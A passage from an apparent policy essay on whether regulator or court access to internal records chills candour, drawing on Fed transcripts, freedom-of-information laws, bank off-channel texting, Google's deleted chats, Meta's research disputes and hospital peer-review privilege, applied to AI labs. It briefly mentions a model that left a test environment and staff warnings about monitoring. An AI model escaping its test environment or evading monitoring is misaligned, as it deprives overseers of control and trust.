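Their model has three members deciding whether to change the interest rate. Able members always read the economy correctly, so they agree with one another, while the others guess. Any disagreement therefore proves that at least one member is not able. Suppose that half of all members are able and that everyone reports honestly. Outsiders who see all three agree will put each member's chance of being able at 64 percent. If the committee splits two to one, they will put it at 50 percent for each member of the majority and 17 percent for the dissenter.

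Members who care about their reputations would rather settle such differences privately over lunch. If all three attend, the committee makes the same decision it would have made if its meetings were secret, and the public learns nothing from the transcript, which shows only unanimity. If only two attend, they agree on a position without knowing what the third has seen, and in the model this usually serves the public worse than secrecy would. Under secrecy, however, members may approve a rate change on weak evidence if outsiders take a change as a sign that everyone agreed, because agreement makes members look competent.

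Greenspan had also predicted that members would talk one on one before meetings and arrive with settled positions. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described such pre-meetings. At first Greenspan spoke with the governors individually in the week before a meeting. Later he used a board meeting the day before, where Meyer found the exchange more genuine than in the formal session. The regional presidents took no part, which would fit the dissent counts, in which objections fell by 71 percent among governors and by 29 percent among presidents.

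Pre-meetings clearly took place, but it is much less clear that publication caused them. Meyer arrived after 1993, so he could not compare the two periods. A chairman also has an obvious reason to canvass colleagues to secure their votes, whoever may read the transcript. Hansen and colleagues addressed the issue by dropping the governors from their data, and their main results became stronger. Private talks in Washington therefore cannot explain why the presidents' style changed. At most, the evidence shows that some debate moved out of the meetings and the rest became stiffer.

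Politicians behave similarly. Swank and colleagues note that Dutch coalition parties promise before elections to debate in the open, then return to settling matters privately. They also cite Stasavage's research on the European Union's Council of Ministers, which used lower-level committees to keep disagreements from becoming public.

### Officials under freedom-of-information laws

Central bankers know in advance which meetings will have their records published. Under freedom-of-information laws, anyone may ask a public body for its records, so officials cannot predict which ones people will request. These laws also cover routine emails and memos, which makes them a closer parallel to regulator access to a lab's chat channel. Critics say such laws lead officials to write less down. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's act in 2000, later regretted it, partly because he thought ministers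 and advisers needed to argue in confidence.

The most thorough British research comes from University College London's Constitution Unit. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover published its study of central government in 2010, five years after the act took effect. They interviewed officials, surveyed people who had made requests and analyzed press coverage. A few officials described colleagues who kept thinner records or avoided email on sensitive subjects, but the researchers found little evidence of a general chilling effect. Officials had other reasons for keeping poor records, including lack of time, fear of leaks and ministers' preference for informal meetings. Some thought it was riskier to have no record of a decision than an embarrassing one. The unit's later study of English local government reached a similar conclusion, though it found some chilling around politically sensitive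 matters.

These studies measured what officials said about record-keeping. Nobody compared a sample of files from before and after 2005 to see whether the later ones contained less frank advice. An official who has stopped writing things down has little reason to admit it to a researcher, since good record-keeping is part of the job. Former ministers who insist the chill is real also have an interest, because they would rather have governed without the act. A parliamentary committee that heard from both camps in 2012 could not say with any certainty that the act had caused a chilling effect.

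The act also lets officials withhold policy advice and frank discussion unless the public interest in disclosure is stronger. Because of that protection, a mild chill under the act is weak evidence of how people would write without it. It does suggest that the possibility of a request is not enough to silence an organization whose staff need records to do their work.

### Recording only the decision

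The Bank of England has tried to get the preparation that publishing transcripts encourages without the conformity. Its rate-setting committee used to talk freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations of its votes on the second. In 2014 the Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, whether it should publish transcripts. Warsh advised it to publish only the second day's and to stop recording the first. In 2015 the Bank committed to both, with transcripts to be published after eight years. Hansen and colleagues approve of the arrangement because members finish their thinking before the second day, and publication should then make them argue more carefully.

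Warsh became chairman of the Fed in May 2026. In a 2023 interview for a book, described in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), he proposed the same split for the FOMC. He said members hedge when they know they are being taped, because they do not want hindsight to prove them wrong. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair who was on the staff in 1993, told Reuters that publication had impeded discussion "to some extent" but that members had also prepared more. He added that recent chairs have also made meetings less spontaneous by hearing colleagues out beforehand. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed, warned that ending the recordings would make people suspicious about how the committee reached its decisions.

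Ellen Meade, who did the early work on dissent and later advised the Fed's board, is not convinced that anything needs fixing. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, she told Hays that members still debate, even though they now speak at length from prepared remarks and seldom interrupt. She said the meetings were still wide-ranging when she left in 2021, and that members continued their arguments over coffee. She thought that to make changes, Warsh would need at least a show of hands from the committee and would have to consult Congress.

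The Fed does not appear to have changed its transcript practice so far. In June Warsh announced task forces whose review covers the minutes and transcripts, and he expected their recommendations by the end of the year, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, is one of the leaders of the communications group, according to the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026). On October 28 Warsh announced that one meeting in 2027 would deal only with long-term strategy, with no vote on rates. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) does not mention meeting transcripts.

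### From the committee room to a lab's chat channel

The Fed studies are good evidence that people change how they talk even when their words will stay private for five years and the eventual readers cannot punish them. FOMC members risked looking foolish to economists, politicians and future employers, but they did not expect to be sued over their remarks. The long delay evidently did not remove their worry about looking foolish, so a lab's staff are unlikely to ignore readers who may subpoena their messages within months.

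The effect could be larger or smaller at a lab than at the Fed, though. Publication of the Fed's transcripts was close to certain, and the personal consequences were modest. The chance that an outsider will use any one message in a lab's channel against its author is probably tiny, but the consequences could be severe.

The benefit of having outsiders read internal records may apply less to AI labs than the harm does. A central banker who cites more figures looks more expert, so publication rewards preparation. An engineer who attaches logs and a probability estimate to a warning also writes a better message, but in a lawsuit those details are more exact evidence of what the company knew. A lab's lawyers may therefore discourage the kind of preparation that publication encouraged at the Fed. An auditor who wants to see careful work and cannot sue would create incentives closer to the Fed's.

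The law also requires the FOMC to meet, staff supply the forecasts, and every member has to say something about interest rates. Studies of its transcripts therefore cannot detect whether people would respond to scrutiny by not investigating a subject at all. When a new governor stayed quiet, eighteen other people still had the same briefing papers, whereas a lab researcher who stays quiet about three odd test runs may be the only person who has looked at them.

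It is easier to imagine the debate moving elsewhere at a lab, where staff can talk at a desk or on a call at any time. This would disadvantage colleagues in other offices and on the night shift, who would be in the regional presidents' position and see only the agreed version in the channel.

A lab could copy the Bank of England by discussing a problem in an unrecorded session and then writing down its decision and reasons. That would keep half-formed guesses off the record, and the written reasons might well improve. But a discarded worry about a model may turn out to have been correct, whereas an interest-rate committee's discarded ideas rarely matter to anyone except historians. If the two OpenAI employees had given their warning about monitoring in an unrecorded session, the only surviving document might have been the executives' explanation of why the tests had to move quickly.

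## Banks and technology companies whose messages are read by regulators and courts

A Fed official who says something foolish on the record risks embarrassment, but a trader, a Google manager or a Meta researcher who does the same can expose their employer to a fine or a lawsuit. That gives employers a reason to control what staff write, and banks and technology companies have often done so through training, software settings and legal review. Their approach depended a good deal on which records the law required them to keep.

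### Banks and personal messaging apps

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires brokerage firms under Rule 17a-4 to keep messages relating to their "business as such," in most cases for three years. The rule covers a text about a client's trade, whatever phone it was sent from, but not a text about lunch. A similar rule covers investment advisers. SEC examiners can ask to see the stored messages without suspecting wrongdoing. They mostly keep what they read confidential, as bank supervisors do, but enforcement cases become public.

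Firms archived email and office chat, but by the late 2010s much of the conversation had moved to texts and WhatsApp on personal phones, which nobody archived. The SEC discovered this while investigating other matters, because JPMorgan had repeatedly answered its document requests without searching employees' own phones. In December 2021 the bank paid $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The SEC then had other firms collect messages from the phones of a sample of their senior and junior bankers and traders, and found business conversations on those phones at one firm after another.

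By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms over off-channel communications. The SEC and CFTC together imposed nearly $3.6 billion in penalties, according to Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties*. The firms also had to admit their failures and hire compliance consultants. *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, lists six factors that an SEC enforcement official said determine the size of a penalty. Self-reporting was the most important, so firms had a reason to search their staff's phones before the SEC asked.

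The campaign has since faded. In January 2025 the SEC charged nine investment advisers and three broker-dealers, and White & Case correctly suggested that these cases might be the last of the sweep (*SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*). Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman that spring, later called the agency's handling of the issue "not the way a regulator should act" (ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025)). In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that the SEC would no longer prioritize cases that involved only off-channel messages (Nicodemus (2026)). In May two industry associations asked the SEC to modernize the advisers' rule as well, complaining of "vastly disproportionate penalties" (ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026)).

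The duty to keep messages remains in force. According to MirrorWeb's *Off-Channel Enforcement*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, still punishes individuals and as of January 2026 had recently barred one from the industry over off-channel messages. MirrorWeb sells archiving software, so it benefits when firms worry about enforcement.

### Convenience or concealment

The penalties are weak evidence of why people used their phones. A firm breaks Rule 17a-4 by failing to keep a message, whatever the sender's motive, so the SEC could settle most of these cases without determining it.

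Much of the evidence suggests that employees used banned channels for convenience. The SEC found that many offenders were managers whose job included enforcing the ban, so their staff were probably not hiding from them, although everyone in the conversation may have been glad that the SEC couldn't see it. One firm failed to archive some 330,000 messages without anyone choosing to evade the rules, because a phone company had mistakenly enabled texting on about 1,700 phones, according to IQ-EQ's *SEC's off-channel communication enforcement continues*. The SEC itself lost nearly a year of texts from the phone of Gary Gensler, the chairman who led the enforcement campaign, through errors that its inspector general considered avoidable.

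Other people were clearly trying to hide their messages, not just using a convenient app. In 2022 the CFTC found that the head of a trading desk at Bank of America had told traders to delete messages from their personal phones and to use Signal, an encrypted app.

Arete, a brokerage, was one of the few firms to fight the charges in court. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that a federal judge rejected the firm's argument that "business as such" was too vague to enforce. But the judge also dismissed a claim that two of the firm's representatives had committed securities fraud by hiding their conduct in off-channel messages. The dismissal suggests that using a private app is weak evidence of a guilty motive, though it doesn't establish that the two had innocent motives, because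 fraud has a demanding legal definition. Most people probably texted because their clients and colleagues did, while a minority used the same apps to conceal things.

Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the campaign made firms try harder to keep records. But as archiving improved, employees could have written more frankly, written more blandly or talked in person more often. To find out which happened, a researcher would need samples of both official and private messages from before and after December 2021, and the firms failed to keep the private ones. Enforcement totals can't replace those samples because the totals rose and fell with the SEC's interest in the subject.

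We would learn little about how people discuss hazards from even a good study of bankers, because traders' texts mostly concern prices and deals. The banks' own incentives are more informative. A bank may be fined for losing a message, so its lawyers want conversations archived, even though some will one day embarrass the bank. No comparable US rule requires an AI lab to keep its everyday chat.

### Google's disappearing chats

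Google had no such rule either, only the general duty to preserve relevant messages once it could foresee a lawsuit. From 2008, Google's internal chat system deleted messages between employees after 24 hours unless someone switched the setting to "history on," according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*. Switching it on partway through a conversation saved only the messages that came afterward, as the Justice Department (2023) pointed out in a court filing. Emails lasted much longer, so employees who wanted to avoid leaving a record could easily do so by using chat.

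Google also ran a training program called "Communicate with Care." Some of its advice was ordinary, such as not writing when angry or tired. But the program also warned employees that a colleague could paste an off-the-record chat into a document or email, and it taught them to copy lawyers on messages and label them as privileged, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*. The Justice Department (2022) alleged that Google had spent almost a decade teaching staff to hide ordinary business messages by adding a lawyer and a generic request for advice. The lawyers often never replied. Edelman notes in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, admitted marking emails as privileged merely to indicate that they were confidential.

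These habits became an issue when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, and others sued over Google's app store. In April 2021, the plaintiffs asked why Google had handed over so few chats. Google replied in October that its system deleted them after a day and that it had let employees decide which to keep, even after the litigation began. Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the exchange in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023).

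The surviving chats were damaging. FBT Gibbons' *Let's Not Just Chat About It* quotes one employee who noted that history was on and advised colleagues to "be mindful of putting anything discoverable here." In another chat, someone mentioned the legal duty to preserve messages and got the reply, "Ok maybe I take you off this convo." Google never checked whether employees were saving what they should. According to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*, Donato concluded that Google intended to subvert the discovery process. He made it pay the plaintiffs' costs of proving this, and later allowed the jury to assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, but it had plenty of other evidence, and nobody can say how much the missing chats mattered.

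Google's defense was that it had told employees under a preservation order not to use chat for topics connected with the case, and to save the messages if they did. Sidley's *United States v. Google LLC* describes notices containing those instructions from the government's separate case over internet search. The written advice was right, but Google could have changed the chat setting for those employees itself. It did so only in February 2023, after Donato had held a hearing on the matter.

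Other judges were as critical but did less. ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'* reports that Amit Mehta, the judge in the search case, called copying lawyers on emails "eyebrow raising" but probably not punishable. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally monopolized search, but he declined to punish it for the lost chats because punishment would not have changed his conclusion. Leonie Brinkema, the judge in a third case about advertising technology, wrote that Google's disregard for the rules on preserving evidence might well deserve sanctions.

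The Google cases are the best evidence in either industry that people take discussion off the record to keep it from a legal adversary. They are much weaker evidence that people became less frank. Colleagues could read one another's chats for a day, and may have written more bluntly knowing the messages would disappear. Deletion was a problem for colleagues who looked for the discussion a week later, and for courts trying to establish what the company had done. The missing discussion probably concerned rivals and contracts, and Donato found that some of it was evidence Google meant to keep from its opponents.

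### Meta's research after the 2021 leak

Meta's records are closer to an AI lab's, because its researchers studied whether its products hurt people. On September 14, 2021, The Wall Street Journal published findings from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one document, 32 percent of teenage girls reported that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

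The next day Mark Zuckerberg emailed his senior executives to ask "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues." The subject line included "privileged and confidential," but New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email in discovery, and it became public in 2026 (The Verge, *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, 2026). Zuckerberg complained that Meta received more criticism than companies that did less research. He wrote that Apple didn't seem to study such harms at all, which had "worked surprisingly well for them," and that YouTube appeared to be deliberately ignoring them.

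The chief executive was making the economists' argument for avoiding knowledge and considering whether to act on it. In reply, Javier Olivan, then a vice president, thought it responsible to continue the research, though perhaps only where there was a clear correlation between Meta's products and a problem. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed, because the research helped Meta make a better product. Guy Rosen, who led the teams working on harmful content, listed options that ranged from centralizing the sensitive research to disbanding the teams and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives chose to centralize, which gave them more control over who could see the results.

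Hughes and Swift (2026) write in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* that Zuckerberg asked whether to stop researching mental health harms. That is stronger than the email's wording, although disbanding the teams would have come close to ending that research. Meta says it still studies sensitive subjects, including the well-being of teenagers.

In that email, Zuckerberg was worried about reporters reading the research, and no regulator had demanded it. Centralizing the research restricted what Meta's own staff could read, so the leak also hurt employees who might have used the findings.

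In 2020 Meta ran a study called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that school districts suing Meta allege it ended the work because of that result. Meta says the study's method was flawed. Either way, the decision came a year before Haugen's documents appeared, so comparing Meta before and after the leak would miss it.

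### The lawyers and the four documents

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers told Congress that the company had manipulated safety research, especially on children using its virtual reality products. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, said in written answers to the Senate that their complaint was about misleading revisions and deleted data that covered up what Meta knew, and that they had never alleged a blanket ban on research (Sattizahn, 2025). The Washington Post reported that after the Haugen leak, Meta's lawyers had suggested reducing the risk of sensitive studies by either involving a lawyer, so that the work might be privileged, or writing about the findings more cautiously and avoiding words such as "illegal."

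Meta said the researchers had stitched examples together to fit a false narrative. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That figure is evidence that research continued, but it doesn't answer the whistleblowers' claim about what happened to the studies, since a company could approve 180 studies and soften every one.

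Better evidence came from a consumer protection lawsuit that the District of Columbia had brought against Meta. It turned on four sets of messages between Meta researchers, written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*:

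- In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta's knowledge of teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use them.
- A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

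Williams held in October 2025 that attorney-client privilege did not protect these messages. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from advice sought to further a crime or fraud and, in the District, can extend to other serious misconduct. She found only probable cause, and said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. Meta replied that the messages reflected routine discussions and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

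Two California courts then considered the same documents and disagreed with her.

| Court | Date | Are the messages privileged? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Superior Court | October 2025 | No | Probable cause that Meta used legal advice to obscure its liability |
| Federal court, Northern California | January 2026 | Yes | Earlier versions of the edited documents survived |
| State court, Los Angeles | January 2026 | Yes | Lawyers may advise on future research if nobody destroys or conceals evidence |
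| D.C. Court of Appeals | July 2026 | Left the D.C. ruling in place | The record did not clearly rule out the lower court's conclusion |

Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* that the federal ruling depended heavily on what had happened to the drafts. In the first two documents, staff had discussed changing the proposal for a study called MYST but ultimately left the language alone. In the fourth, they had edited the slides on a lawyer's advice. Meta still had the earlier versions, so the court ordered it to hand them over and let the plaintiffs compare them. In the court's view, nobody had destroyed anything, and the messages about the lawyers' advice could stay private. If the earlier versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could try again to obtain those messages.

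This is a sensible way to handle edited documents, where a court can recover the paragraph a lawyer deleted. It works less well for research that lawyers block or redesign, because a court cannot recover data that was never collected, such as teenagers' answers to a question that a lawyer removed from a survey.

In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued that the D.C. ruling would itself have a chilling effect. They said that lawyers routinely tell employees to separate opinion from fact and to avoid writing that something "is negligence." If courts treated such advice as misconduct, companies would stop asking for it and might censor themselves more crudely. The argument has some merit, because a lawyer who stops an engineer from presenting a guess as the company's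 conclusion has made the message more accurate. But to defend privilege, the groups also cited as normal practice a legal guide which recommends that counsel tell employees to stop writing memos about a dispute, which can fairly be called a chilling effect.

The dispute over privilege continued when four states' claims against Meta went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research were business advice and not privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She planned to rule on Sattizahn's conversations with lawyers one at a time, and doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram.

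A few days later the states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data on teen safety from a presentation for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, to reduce "litigation exposure risk." Mosseri told the court that this was "all news to me," as Law360's *'News To Me'* reported. He had an obvious interest in saying he hadn't known. But if he was telling the truth, fear of a lawsuit kept safety data from the person best placed to act on it. Of all these cases, this comes closest to the harm that people fear at AI labs, and it happened without any researcher needing to be afraid, since the researchers had already gathered the data and put it on a slide.

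### Research as evidence

The lawyers were right that research could hurt Meta in court. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million, and a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a young woman $6 million (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Both companies disputed the Los Angeles verdict. Jurors in that case saw a Meta memo reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13 (The Public's Radio, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million*).

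Meta settled the Oakland case on August 26, a week into the trial and before Zuckerberg was due to testify. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company agreed to pay $17 billion to 47 states, most of which were not part of that trial, and to add safety features for children. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) cites court records showing a sum of up to $16.8 billion. Either figure is about one month of Meta's revenue.

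*Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Meta employed social scientists to study its effects on users, and that plaintiffs used their work against it. It also reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, said the internal findings seemed to contradict the way Meta portrayed itself in public. The research was most dangerous to Meta in combination with its public assurances. Other companies could draw the bad lesson that they should study their products less. That would avoid this kind of liability, but so would publishing what they find or fixing the product.

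Without outside access to internal records, the public would have learned much less about social media's harms. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* introduces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that became public through leaks or lawsuits. Its compilers include Jonathan Haidt, a prominent critic of social media, so their selection is unlikely to favor the company. Even so, outsiders could not have examined those studies if Meta alone had decided what to release.

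### Whether companies now study harms less

The evidence that companies have cut back on research since 2021 is suggestive but thin. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports growing concern that firms may reduce sensitive research or restrict access to it, but this concern doesn't show that they have. In August 2026 a Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that user research should stay inside the company, because the 2021 leak had shown how others would misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The analyst was arguing against publishing research, and could hold that view while doing as much research as before.

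Documents that became public in October 2026 bear more directly on the question. They show Meta rebuffing internal proposals to study social media's effects on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor (2026) argues that they also contain explicit plans to choose study designs that would favor the company. A count of studies would miss this bias because it would include surveys designed to find nothing.

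Measuring a decline would require a list of the studies researchers proposed before and after the leak, with the company's reasons for refusing some of them. Companies rarely publish such lists. Outsiders instead have the documents that plaintiffs' lawyers found and chose to file. Those lawyers look for suppression, so their filings tend to leave out studies that company lawyers did not interfere with. The filings also miss advice that company lawyers gave in meetings and nobody wrote down. The D.C. ruling was possible only because Meta's researchers repeated the lawyers' advice to one another in chat messages, even though the company had good reason to expect outsiders to read them.

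Meta could sell advertising without knowing how Instagram affected teenagers, but an AI lab that never learns why its model left a test environment may be unable to sell the model as a reliable agent. This commercial incentive should protect research into model behavior more than research into effects on users. A study of whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier is commercially much like Project Mercury, and it is probably the kind of safety work that a lab's lawyers would be quickest to discourage.

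## Medicine: incident reports, peer review and fear of lawsuits

Hospitals face much the same problem as Meta when they write down what they learn about harm. A patient whose surgeon made a mistake can sue, and the hospital's own analysis of the mistake may be the best evidence in the case. But the hospital needs that analysis to prevent the next mistake, so American lawmakers have made much of it privileged. Florida voters later took most of that protection away, which gave researchers a chance to see what people do when frank writing loses legal protection.

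### What hospitals write after an error

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner. Staff note the dose and the treatment that followed in the patient's medical record. Someone should then file an incident report, a short account for the hospital's safety staff, usually on an electronic form. If a doctor's judgment is in doubt, a committee of other doctors may conduct a peer review to consider whether the care was good enough and whether the doctor should go on practicing at the hospital. After a serious event, a team may also carry out a root-cause analysis to trace the error to the conditions that allowed it, such as two strengths of the drug in nearly identical vials.

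A patient who sues can use each document differently. The incident report is an early account, often written before anyone consulted a lawyer. Peer-review minutes may show that the doctor's own colleagues agreed the care was poor, which the patient would otherwise need a paid expert to prove. A root-cause analysis may mention earlier mix-ups with the same vials, which helps prove that the hospital knew about the danger.

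| Document | What it is for | Can a US patient who sues usually get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record | Treating the patient | Yes |
| Incident report | Alerting the hospital | Depends on the state and on why the hospital wrote it |
| Peer-review minutes | Judging a doctor's care | Seldom, outside Florida |
| Root-cause analysis | Finding what allowed the error | Seldom, if the hospital prepared it within a protected system |

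### State privilege and the federal Act

Doctors on a peer-review committee may worry that a colleague they criticize will sue them. A 1986 federal law gives them immunity from damages if they followed a fair procedure and reasonably believed they were improving care. That law does not keep the committee's minutes out of court, but state legislatures have passed laws that do. Every state except New Jersey has some form of peer-review privilege, according to *Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016). The privilege stops a malpractice plaintiff from obtaining the committee's material or using it at trial. The plaintiff can still get the medical record and question witnesses about the treatment.

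In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals, and it called for reporting systems that did not punish the people who used them. Congress later added a national system through the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created patient safety organizations. These organizations collect reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and send back advice. A hospital association, a hospital chain or an independent company can run one, but a health insurer cannot.

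To use the Act, a hospital sets up an internal system where staff write safety reports and analyses, which the hospital passes to the patient safety organization. Those documents become "patient safety work product." With narrow exceptions, courts and agencies cannot subpoena them, litigants cannot get them in discovery, and disciplinary boards cannot use them as evidence. The Act also forbids a hospital from punishing an employee for reporting in good faith. The patient safety organization can share its data more widely only after de-identifying it, which removes anything that would reveal who made a report.

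This protection does not cover medical records, billing records or anything else that exists separately from the safety system. Sending a copy to a patient safety organization does not change the status of the original. Otherwise a hospital could hide a patient's chart from the patient by forwarding it. Attorney-client privilege has roughly the same limit as the Act.

It is less clear that privilege improves peer review. Scheutzow (1999), in *State Medical Peer Review*, compared the strength of each state's protections with the number of disciplinary actions its hospitals reported to a national data bank. Benson and colleagues quote the finding that only a strong penalty for failing to report affected reporting. But Scheutzow had to assume that more peer review leads to more discipline. A good committee might catch a doctor's problems early enough to make discipline unnecessary, and the number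 of disciplinary actions reveals little about how frankly its members spoke.

Benson and colleagues would abolish the protections. They argue that secrecy lets committees go easy on friends and treat rivals harshly, because nobody outside can check the reasoning. Defenders usually reply that without secrecy, doctors would refuse to serve or would say nothing critical. The two sides disagree mainly about whether reviewers fear lawsuits more than they enjoy being unaccountable, and Scheutzow's figures do not show which motive is stronger.

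### Florida opens the records

In 2004 Florida's doctors campaigned for a constitutional amendment to limit lawyers' earnings from malpractice cases. The state's trial lawyers responded with two amendments of their own. One, Amendment 7, gave patients a right to "any records made or received in the course of business" about adverse medical incidents. Voters approved it with 81 percent of the vote, according to *Peer Review Is Threatened, but (P)So What* (Arnold, 2013).

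Before the amendment, patients could see their own medical records and hospitals had to tell them about adverse incidents, but patients could not see every record of an incident (Florida Senate, 2005). Claudia Mejia became the symbol of the amendment. She caught a flesh-eating infection in a hospital after giving birth, and doctors amputated her legs and most of her arms. She fought a long court battle for records that might explain what had happened.

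Amendment 7 let patients see reports of near misses and of incidents involving other patients, with identities removed. South Florida Hospital News' *What Remains of Peer Review After Amendment 7* says the amendment also opened minutes and notes from peer review and from morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss cases that went badly.

In 2005 the legislature tried to allow access only to final reports, which would have kept committees' working notes private. The state's supreme court struck down that limit and most of the others in 2008. Horty Springer's *Florida Hospital Waterman, Inc. v. Buster* (2008) notes that the court also applied the right to records from before the amendment. Doctors who had written frankly under a promise of confidentiality lost that protection, which gave other doctors a reason to doubt future promises.

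Hospitals then invoked the federal Act to keep documents confidential. In a 2017 case, the plaintiff argued that the Act did not protect documents a hospital also kept for another purpose, according to Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents*. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiff and held that the Act did not override Amendment 7. Internet Law Commentary's *Charles v. Southern Baptist* reports that the judges disliked the idea that a hospital could make a report privileged by putting it in a certain file. The US Supreme Court let the decision stand (Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*). In another 2017 case, described by Holland & Knight (2017), the Florida court allowed disclosure of an outside review that a hospital's attorney had ordered because a patient was expected to sue.

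### What changed in Florida's hospitals

Barach wrote in *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation* (December 2005) that incident reporting had started to decline and that many organizations were telling staff not to discuss adverse events without a lawyer present. Morbidity and mortality conferences had reportedly stopped or become bland, and some presenters were using fictitious data. Teaching hospitals were keeping medical students out of meetings about patient harm.

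Amendment 7 did serious damage if that was typical, but Barach gave no figures for the decline and called the evidence about conferences anecdotal. Barach was associate dean for patient safety at the University of Miami's medical school, and so was well placed to hear such stories, but was also a strong opponent of the amendment. The article appeared barely a year after the vote, when nobody knew how broadly the courts would read the new right.

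Arnold reached a milder conclusion about the period after the 2008 ruling. Hospitals seemed to be conducting as much peer review as before but writing less of it down. They could hardly stop, because accreditation required a review process and they needed one to keep out dangerous doctors whose mistakes they might have to pay for. At a law firm's conference that spring, speakers recommended "more conversation and little to no written notes." A lawyer for the Florida Hospital Association said people writing peer-review documents had become "a little more cautious in what they write down."

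This fits two of the ways the researcher with three odd test runs might respond, by moving the discussion off the record or by wording it guardedly. There is also a hint that some hospitals avoid finding out about problems. Arnold cites a television investigation in which a hospital's risk manager testified that the hospital was not keeping track of adverse incidents. However, the risk manager was explaining why the hospital had no records to hand over, so the testimony may describe a legal tactic better than the hospital's safety work.

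Arnold's main evidence, though, is about hospitals' use of patient safety organizations. Florida hospitals had an unusually strong reason to join one, because the federal Act seemed to protect them from Amendment 7. Yet the organization run by the state's hospital associations served only 36 hospitals in 2012, when the larger association had about 205 members. Hospitals may have feared disclosure less than they claimed. They may also have doubted that the Act would protect them, and the 2017 ruling showed that this doubt was reasonable.

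Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incident report counts before and after Amendment 7 in Florida with those in a similar state that kept its privilege. That comparison would be difficult because in 2004 Florida also created a voluntary program for reporting near misses and required safety training for health professionals. Amendment 7 is therefore decent evidence that legal exposure changes what people put in writing, but very weak evidence about how many hazards they stop reporting.

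### Denmark's protected reports

Denmark changed its law in the opposite direction. Its Act on Patient Safety, in force since January 2004, obliges hospital staff to report adverse events to a national system. In return, they cannot face discipline from their employer, action by the health authorities or criminal punishment as a result of the report. Staff filed more than 5,000 reports in the first year. After the government extended the system to general practice, pharmacies and local care services in 2010, the number rose to well over 100,000 a year.

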